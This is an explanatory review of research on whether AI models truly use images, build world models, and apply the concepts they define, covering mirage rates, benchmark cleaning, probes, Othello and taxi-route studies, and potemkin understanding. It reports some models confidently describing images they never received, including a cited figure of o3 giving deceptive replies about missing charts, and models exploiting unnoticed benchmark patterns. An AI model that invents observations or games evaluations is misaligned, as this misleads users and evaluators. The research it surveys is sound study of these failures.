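Benchmark builders often look for such giveaways by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with reasons. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

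That is too lopsided to be chance. The researchers suggest that a model works in two modes, relying on what it can openly infer from the question when told to guess, and also exploiting patterns in the benchmark that people have not noticed when it behaves as if it had an image. This fits another of their results. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, as one would expect if it had learned the benchmark's patterns or some of its answers. But the instruction to guess could have lowered scores in other ways, such as by making the model reason more cautiously or reject answers it had partly memorized. Only one model took this test, and nobody examined its internal workings.

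### What the trace can't establish and removing the image can

Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in traces written with images and those written without, though this was their own impression and not the result of a blind test. Both kinds of trace name features of a picture and derive the answer from them. If they are right, nobody can establish by reading a trace that the model used an image, even when the reasoning is coherent, because an invented shadow on the lung supports a diagnosis of pneumonia as well as a real one does.

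The mirage rates lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a model gives a confident description every time it receives an image, and 60% of the time when it receives none. A confident description is only 1.7 times as likely with an image as without one. At a mirage rate of 95%, the ratio is 1.05, and the description is almost no evidence that the model received an image.

Removing the image is more informative, because if accuracy collapses, the model must have been using the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. The table shows the average across models for six of the benchmarks.

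| Benchmark | Correct without image | Correct with image | Said that the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

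The models clearly used the documents, since an invoice number can't be guessed from the question. They also reported missing images more often on the benchmarks where the answers depended most on the images. That pattern largely disappears among questions of the same format, so it may just mean that models are more likely to pick a multiple-choice letter than to make up an invoice number.

The small gains in the bottom rows are harder to interpret because Ahmed and colleagues limited most replies to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 with extended thinking scored 44% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 65.5% with them, a gain of about 22 points instead of 1. GPT-5.5's results are barely usable because it gave no reply to 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them.

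### A model that could do without the image may still use it

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the technology, called the Stanford paper by Asadi and colleagues "damning". It is damning about the benchmarks, but Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images, and their results would not support that.

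A doctor who hears that a lifelong smoker has been coughing up blood may suspect lung cancer before she sees the X-ray. She can still read the X-ray, and it may change her mind. Similarly, a model's correct answer without the image does not show whether the model uses the image when it has one.

Replacing the image instead of removing it helps show whether a model used it. Ahmed and colleagues define a model's grounding as the average change in its probabilities for the possible answers when another image replaces the original. The measure is zero only if the image makes no difference to those probabilities. If we swap the smoker's X-ray for one of healthy lungs and the model still reports a tumour in the upper left lobe, its report was not based on the picture. If the model changes its report, it has used the picture, regardless of what it would have guessed without one.

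### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy for benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Test all the models, now with images, on what is left.

B-Clean has an optional step in which a text-only model, trained on the benchmark, identifies further questions to remove. Even without that step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks when run with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

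Many of the removed questions may have been good. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models and found that it would remove 61% of multiple-choice questions and 86% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 70% and 97% if the models had guessed at random. On questions like these, the number that B-Clean removes is therefore a poor measure of how badly a benchmark leaks. Asking each question several times without the image would help separate reliable shortcuts from luck.

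After cleaning, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning itself causes part of such a fall, because B-Clean keeps the questions that the models guessed wrong, and a model that relies on the text will tend to make the same wrong guess again. Asadi and colleagues therefore say that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

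On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, all three models answered between 67% and 73% of the remaining questions correctly, although none had answered any of them correctly without the images. Luck on a second attempt could explain some of these correct answers, but most must depend on the images.

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it found the correct answer. For the best possible model that ignores images, the average penalty exceeds that of the best possible model by

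I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once the model also has the image V. Suppose that the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" for 90% of images, and that the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains by looking.

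The penalty also never covers missing images, because the training data contain no examples of them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model responds as if it had been given the sort of image that usually accompanies the question. This would explain the bias towards disease, if medical images get into the training data mainly because they show something noteworthy.

They have not confirmed that models fill the gap in this way, but an experiment supports the rest of the account. When they further trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions with the right images, its mirage rate on black or wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. When the training also included black and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct reply, the rate fell to 6%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about genuine images left the rate at 77%, so it apparently needed training on black or wrong images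 to learn to recognise them.

The full method lowered the mirage rate in all ten open models tested, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%, but the models also refused valid images more often. Across four training runs, the same model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to admit when an image was missing. Its GPT-5 system card from August 2025 reports that o3 gave deceptive replies to 87% of questions about missing charts, while GPT-5 with thinking did so for 9%. Yet Asadi and colleagues later found average mirage rates above 60% for every model they tested, including versions of GPT-5. The tests used different questions and settings, so it isn't clear whether the training failed to carry over from charts to other pictures or whether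 it works mainly when the model reasons first.

### Newer models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on about 19,000 pairs of questions and images. A quarter of the pairs had the right image. The rest had a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or an image of a different kind. The published mirage rates are shares of all the pairs, so they cannot exceed 75%. As a share of only the pairs with a black or wrong image, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

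These figures are probably too high. The judge checked only for uncertainty about a missing image, so it could count a reply as a mirage even if the reply accurately described the wrong picture or pointed out that the picture was unrelated. When Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of this type with human annotators on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge found a mirage rate of 74% and the humans found 39%.

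The same models did much better when Miah and colleagues made them first classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. GPT-5.4 then mistook a bad image for a related one 24% of the time, Kimi-K3 16% and Claude Opus 4.8 15%. These models could usually recognise a bad image, but often did not mention it when they were only asked the question. Their performance on the ordinary prompt therefore understated their competence. Weaker models gained little from the extra step, and one classified every image as related.

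Miah and colleagues also built a detector that does not use the model's reply. A separate network compares the question with patches of the image and blocks the answer if they do not seem to match. On its own, the detector let through 10% of the bad images. It did no better than chance at telling one patient's chest X-ray from another's, and swapping the two might be the easiest mistake for a busy hospital to make.

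### Probes for answers not based on the image

Even if the trace looks the same either way, the model's internal activity might differ. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to detect when a model had received an image but had not based its answer on it.

The researchers needed examples with known labels to train a probe, but nobody can observe directly whether a model relied on an image. They therefore ran each question again without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the original reply a mirage. If it said that it needed the image, they labelled the original reply grounded. They left out unclear cases. They also had another model reword each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage and another did not. This gave them pairs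 of replies about the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

On these pairs, simple probes of the models' main internal activity were right 57% to 75% of the time (chance is 50%), depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier given only the words of the reply was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every case, but sometimes by only one to three percentage points.

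Another kind of probe reached between 71% and 97%. It used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, so it needs a second run with the image removed. But anyone who has done that run can read the reply to see whether the model still answers, which is how Ben-Levi and colleagues assigned the labels.

A more serious problem is that the labels record whether the model would have given the same answer without the image. As the example of the doctor and the coughing smoker shows, that is different from ignoring the image. A model that would have predicted a tumour without the X-ray, but also detected one in it, would get the label "mirage". Even a perfect probe for these labels would therefore not establish which answers were grounded.

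Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model forms something like an internal picture and answers from that, and sometimes it answers from the wording of the question without representing any picture. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues to the answer and a model would have to imagine the image. If they are right, removing such clues from benchmarks and training data would not stop a model from imagining pictures. They present the two-cause explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the suspected internal picture and checking whether the answer changes with it.

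## Board games, taxi routes and orbits: predictions and the model of the world behind them

Researchers had already run that kind of test on a much simpler network, by changing its internal record of a game board and checking whether its moves changed too. Their experiment began a series of studies of *world models*. A world model is a network's internal representation of the situation it is dealing with and of how that situation can change. If a network always gives a taxi driver correct directions across Manhattan, a passenger may conclude that it has something like a map of Manhattan and could also route around a closed street. The studies test whether consistently correct outputs come from a consistent world model.

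### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which change with every move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no rules or information about a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games cannot explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that open on square C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of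 the time.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to tell, from its activity at one layer, whether each square was empty, black or white. A simple program can supply the right answers by replaying the moves. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified at least 25%.

That probe was a small neural network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black and white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified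 up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

### Reading the board and editing it

A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the board. The list of moves determines where every disc is, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from a network that only stored the moves. The poor results on the untrained network suggest that the probe was not computing the board entirely on its own. But even if the network does compute the board, its predictions might depend on something else.

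Li and colleagues therefore gave the network part of a game and, without changing the moves in the input, adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. Then they compared the network's most probable next moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been relying on similar games from its training. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the pattern of activity for "mine" or "yours".

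Editing the model's internal board gives much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the model's predictions then match the edited board rather than the board that the list of moves would produce.

However, from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the network's complete representation of the board. Late in the game most squares are full, and a network may be able to pick out legal moves with simpler rules. Editing the represented board still changed the network's late moves, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once to add numbers.

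*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Two tests for a consistent map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

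Two better tests come from the theory of *finite automata*, systems with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a city, a taxi's position and destination make up the state, and its turns are the moves between states.

- *Same state, same continuations.* Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same hotel. Any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a model should allow the same continuations for both.
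- *Different states, different continuations.* Two corners may both allow a turn to the north, but from one a taxi can drive four blocks north and from the other only three. A classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, guarantees that some series of moves distinguishes any two states that really differ. It may be several moves long, so a test that looks only at the next move can miss the difference.

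The researchers built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained each transformer on one of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random variation to imitate traffic, or random walks. Each transformer received only the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east".

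The networks did extremely well by the usual standards. Almost 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they wrote were valid. The network trained on shortest paths wrote the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe could also usually identify the taxi's current intersection.

The table shows how the networks did on the same-state test and what happened when the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with the probability shown, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. They made sure the destination could still be reached.

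| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Same-state test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with variation | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path network usually could not cope with a closed street, even when it had produced a perfect route. The probe was also misleading, because it could recover the taxi's position from the network's activity in 91% of cases even though the network rarely treated two routes to the same position alike.

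The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly and coped with detours at every second turn, but it failed the same-state test half the time. That test is very strict. For each pair of routes ending in the same state, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. A single turn below the threshold failed the whole pair, even if its probability was 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the network scored 100%.

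### Impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They had the network write routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. When a direction was legal, their program drew the real street. When a direction was illegal, the program added whichever false street allowed the largest number of later directions to work. The resulting map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and flyovers that crossed above other streets.

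A few random errors in otherwise correct directions could also produce false streets. To check this, the researchers took correct routes and added random errors to the same proportion of them, about 20%. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random. But the drawing program assumes that there is a single map to recover. The network may instead have many learned patterns that do not form a map, rather than a map with impossible streets in it.

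### Learning from random games

The same tests revealed a difference between two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games. Both usually made legal moves, and probes could read the board fairly well from both. But the random-game network gave matching continuations for 98% of boards, compared with 0% for the championship network. With detours at 10% of moves, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

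The well-known edits to the inner board are therefore evidence about a network with unusually good training data. Expert players and efficient taxi drivers reach only a small share of the possible positions and routes, so a network trained on them has few examples of recovering from strange positions. The random data sets were also far larger, with 20 million games against about 112,000 expert games, and 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths. Variety may matter more than quantity, because a network trained on 31 million shortest paths with variation was no better than one trained on the 2.9 million without it.

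### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton. This is a question about grounding in the sense of capturing the real cause.

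The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict forces instead of positions. They reasoned that how a learner generalizes from a few examples reveals what it already knows. A network that already represented the masses and distances should need very few examples to learn a simple formula that combines them.

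The model did not learn Newton's law of gravitation. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the force at the others poorly. In a larger test, a program that searches for the equation that best fits a set of numbers was run on the model's predictions. It found a different equation for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), leaves out distance. When the program was run on predictions from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

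That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun is almost the same whatever the planet's mass, so the transformer could learn very little about m₁ from positions. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers had scaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses, and the forces it predicted still fitted a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

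### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and even after training it had only a rough representation of this. It therefore lacked the accurate positions it needed to calculate distances, and so could not calculate forces.

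Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and, during training, added small random errors to the earlier positions so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions improved, but what it learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. When it received the last 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly and the forces less well. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true.

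The network with 100 positions predicted orbits better. It had a consistent model of the orbits, Kepler's rather than Newton's. Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore doesn't show that the network has no world model, because a test for one model can miss another that serves the task better.

The evidence that the network represents Newton's forces is weaker than it looks. A body's next position depends on its last two positions and the force on it, so any network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They did not edit the network's representation of the forces to see whether its predictions changed, although Li and colleagues had done this with the board. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's pull the same in every system, so the network had no masses to work out.

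### How good does an inner model have to be?

A defender of these networks can reply that a partial model is often enough, and the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues provides some support for this. They also took networks that already played Othello and trained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong in places but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had recovered what the study calls "enough of" the board to find those moves. Vafa and colleagues present this as a weakness, and it is one if somebody wants to use the network for something else. Yet the partial model was useful for other tasks too. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves could then learn to say which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

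People also get by with incomplete mental maps. A commuter may know two ways to the station without being able to say how they cross. Scientific models, too, can predict well even when they are wrong about the world. Ptolemy's system gave good predictions of where the planets and the Moon would appear in the sky, although it implied that the Moon was twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. So an incoherent map does not prove that a network lacks competence at the task it was trained for.

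But this reply also makes good directions weaker evidence of a good map. The commuter's directions to the station don't show that she could find her way there from any street in the city. She can also read the street signs if she gets lost, while the taxi networks had only the list of turns. Whether a partial model is enough depends on which situations the competence is supposed to cover, and most people would expect a competent navigator to cope with a closed street.

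### Better training

Another reply is that the taxi results reflect how the networks were trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) returned to the random-walk routes and trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because they found that performance had not settled after a single pass. They also tried other training objectives, including their own, which trains the network to predict its next internal state as well as the next turn. This encourages the network to compress the route so far into a summary of what matters for the rest of the trip.

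| Training on random walks | Same-state test | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only, one pass (original study) | 50% | 74% |
| Next turn only, six passes | 65% | 85% |
| Several turns, predicted jointly | 32% | 87% |
| Several turns, predicted separately | 64% | 95% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 71% | 95% |

Longer training alone apparently removed much of the problem, and the new objective removed more. The table also gives reason to doubt that the same-state test measures robustness. The network trained to predict several turns jointly scored only half as well on that test as the network trained for six passes to predict the next turn, but it handled detours slightly better. In the original study, same-state scores and performance on detours had risen and fallen roughly together.

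Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on just two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened A→D, a connection on neither route, because C and D both lead to E and the training signal did not distinguish them. The researchers call such connections structural hallucinations, and they reduced them by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it actually reaches.

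### Large language models

All of these networks learned a single narrow domain from scratch. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. For the same-state test, they wrote pairs of clue sets that left the same seatings possible, and asked the models whether each of five further statements was consistent with each set. GPT-4 gave the same answers for both sets in only 21% of cases, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so in 53%.

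These figures come from old models, and they exaggerate the incoherence. A model passes only if its verdicts match on all five statements. If it judged each statement correctly 85% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would pass about 23% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore have mostly kept track of the seating and still received its score because of ordinary mistakes.

The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though the force multiplied by the square of the distance is the same at every point of an orbit. Their training data surely included Newton's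 law, so the models failed to recognise where it applied.

More recent work tests whether language models can simulate a world over many steps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that in 2024 even strong models were unreliable at predicting how the state of a text game would change after an action, particularly when the change required arithmetic or was not caused by the player. Training helps a great deal. In *From Word to World* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to simulate environments by describing the result of each action. In three structured environments, the models scored between 91% and 96% for consistency, meaning that sequences of actions that worked in the simulation usually worked in the real environment. For a simulated online shop, where a search can return almost anything, the score was typically below 80%, but it rose when the researchers supplied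 some real observations during the simulation.

*World Agent* (2026) had eight models run a simulated world in which earlier events constrained later ones. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking which events caused which. So if a model tells a consistent story in a world whose rules come from software, that is weak evidence that it could do the same while maintaining the rules itself.

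## Defining a concept and using it

A language model might define a concept correctly without being able to use it, just as a network can give a taxi driver correct directions without having a consistent map of the city. Teachers seldom worry about this with people, because a student who can say what a haiku is can usually recognise one. A good definition saves the teacher from testing her on hundreds of poems. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether one can also infer from a model's correct definition that it can use the concept. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

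### Keystone questions

An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that the three lines of a haiku should have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

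To make this precise, let *X* be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have, including their misunderstandings. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of strings such that

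if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

In other words, a person who is right about everything in the keystone set must have understood the concept.

Suppose that people have only two interpretations of a haiku, 5-7-5 and 5-8-5. You can then tell whether someone understands haikus by asking if a 5-7-5 poem is one. But a model might have an interpretation that no person has, such as that any three-line poem about nature is a haiku. If the 5-7-5 poem is about nature, the model will give the right answer and still be wrong about haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, where the model's interpretation *f* agrees with the correct interpretation *f*\* on the whole keystone set, the questions that are enough to test a person, but differs from it elsewhere.

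They conclude that exams for people are valid for models if models have the same set of possible interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam still works if models have misunderstandings that people don't, as long as its questions catch them. But examiners choose questions to catch human mistakes, so if those questions catch a mistake that only models make, it is by luck.

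Melanie Mitchell, who has a similar worry, regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to study it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language. Children don't pass arithmetic tests that way, so nobody had designed the tests to prevent it.

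### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions (211 of 224) were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use the concept in three ways:

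- *Classifying*: saying whether a given example is an instance of the concept.
- *Generating*: producing an example that meets some extra conditions.
- *Editing*: changing an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, then seemed to recognise this.

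After a correct definition, the models' failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses would get half of the classifying examples right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean chance. The models therefore classified 27.5% of the examples wrongly. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of those tasks.

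Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding. One prompt required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can gain unless another loses. Sometimes it also barred repeated numbers. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on this task. Two models failed every generating task in game theory, while six of the seven failed fewer than a fifth of those on psychological biases. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the rate for editing mostly reflects that field.

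The bias classification tasks have a different weakness. Psychologists read posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting" and judged whether each writer showed a given bias. The majority opinion of three of them counted as correct. Informed readers can disagree about whether a stranger is catastrophizing, so a model could understand the concept and still be marked wrong.

### Judging its own examples

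A model that fails to use a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may have conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an instance of the concept.

A model that consistently treated 5-8-5 as the haiku pattern would write 5-8-5 poems and then accept them as haikus. All its poems would be wrong, but it would never contradict itself. A contradiction is therefore a sign that the model did not apply the same idea both times. The researchers again doubled the rate, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as chance would produce. The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini (the paper's text gives the lowest as 0.02) to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so the models contradicted themselves in 1.5% to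 32% of cases.

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing | Self-contradiction (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

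Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from incoherent ideas as well as mistaken ones. The table supports this for only two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves far more than the others but had some of the lowest failure rates. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but failed about half of its edits, which looks more like consistent mistakes or trouble with the extra conditions.

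Even a contradiction does not always show that a model interprets a concept in two ways. In the rhyming example, GPT-4o may have interpreted the concept correctly throughout and only failed to find a rhyme. If a model does interpret a concept in conflicting ways, it has no single interpretation *f*, so the formal framework does not strictly apply to it.

In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a similar finding from an earlier study. In that study, from 2024, GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-generated text and images. One of its researchers, Nouha Dziri, called this a paradox, because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

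Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automatic version of the self-judgement test on exam questions from MMLU. When a model answered a question correctly, it then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers, along with versions in which it had planted a subtle mistake. The grades were wrong 31% of the time (0.62 when doubled). In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people, where a great-grandfather of one was the brother of a great-grandfather of the other. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

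The researchers call 0.62 a lower bound on the rate of potemkins because a model may also approve wrong answers. It is a lower bound only if every grading error comes from misunderstanding the concept, but people who understand a subject also overlook subtle mistakes. The figure for o3-mini was 0.66, although that model had been the most consistent in the other test.

### How much a definition proves

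People can also recite definitions they cannot apply, as *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. The post adds that Mancoridis and colleagues never show that any set of questions is a keystone, even for people. If students can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium without understanding it, then a model that does the same is not failing in an inhuman way. The study includes examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept supposedly would not make, but it did not give the tasks to any people. The critic guesses, also without data, that people would fail less often than the models.

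In this study, a correct definition was almost useless for predicting success, because the models nearly always gave one. They succeeded at 60% of the generating tasks after a correct definition. Even if they had failed every such task after a wrong definition, their overall success rate would have been 57%, so learning that a model had defined a concept correctly would raise its expected success rate by three points at most. A correct definition from a student is probably better evidence, because many students who don't understand Nash equilibrium can't define it.

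Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer exams, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest gains. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

### Rules without a dictionary entry

The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the 32-concept test on models from 2026. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest study, and it adapts the test to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

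Five models did this for 400 puzzles. For each puzzle, they also had to write a program that applies the rule (the definition), say which of five further pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work out a possible "before" grid from an "after" grid. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model succeeded on.

| Model | Usual test | Define | Classify | Generate | Edit | Work backwards | All five new tasks |
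|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 79 | 76 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 58 |
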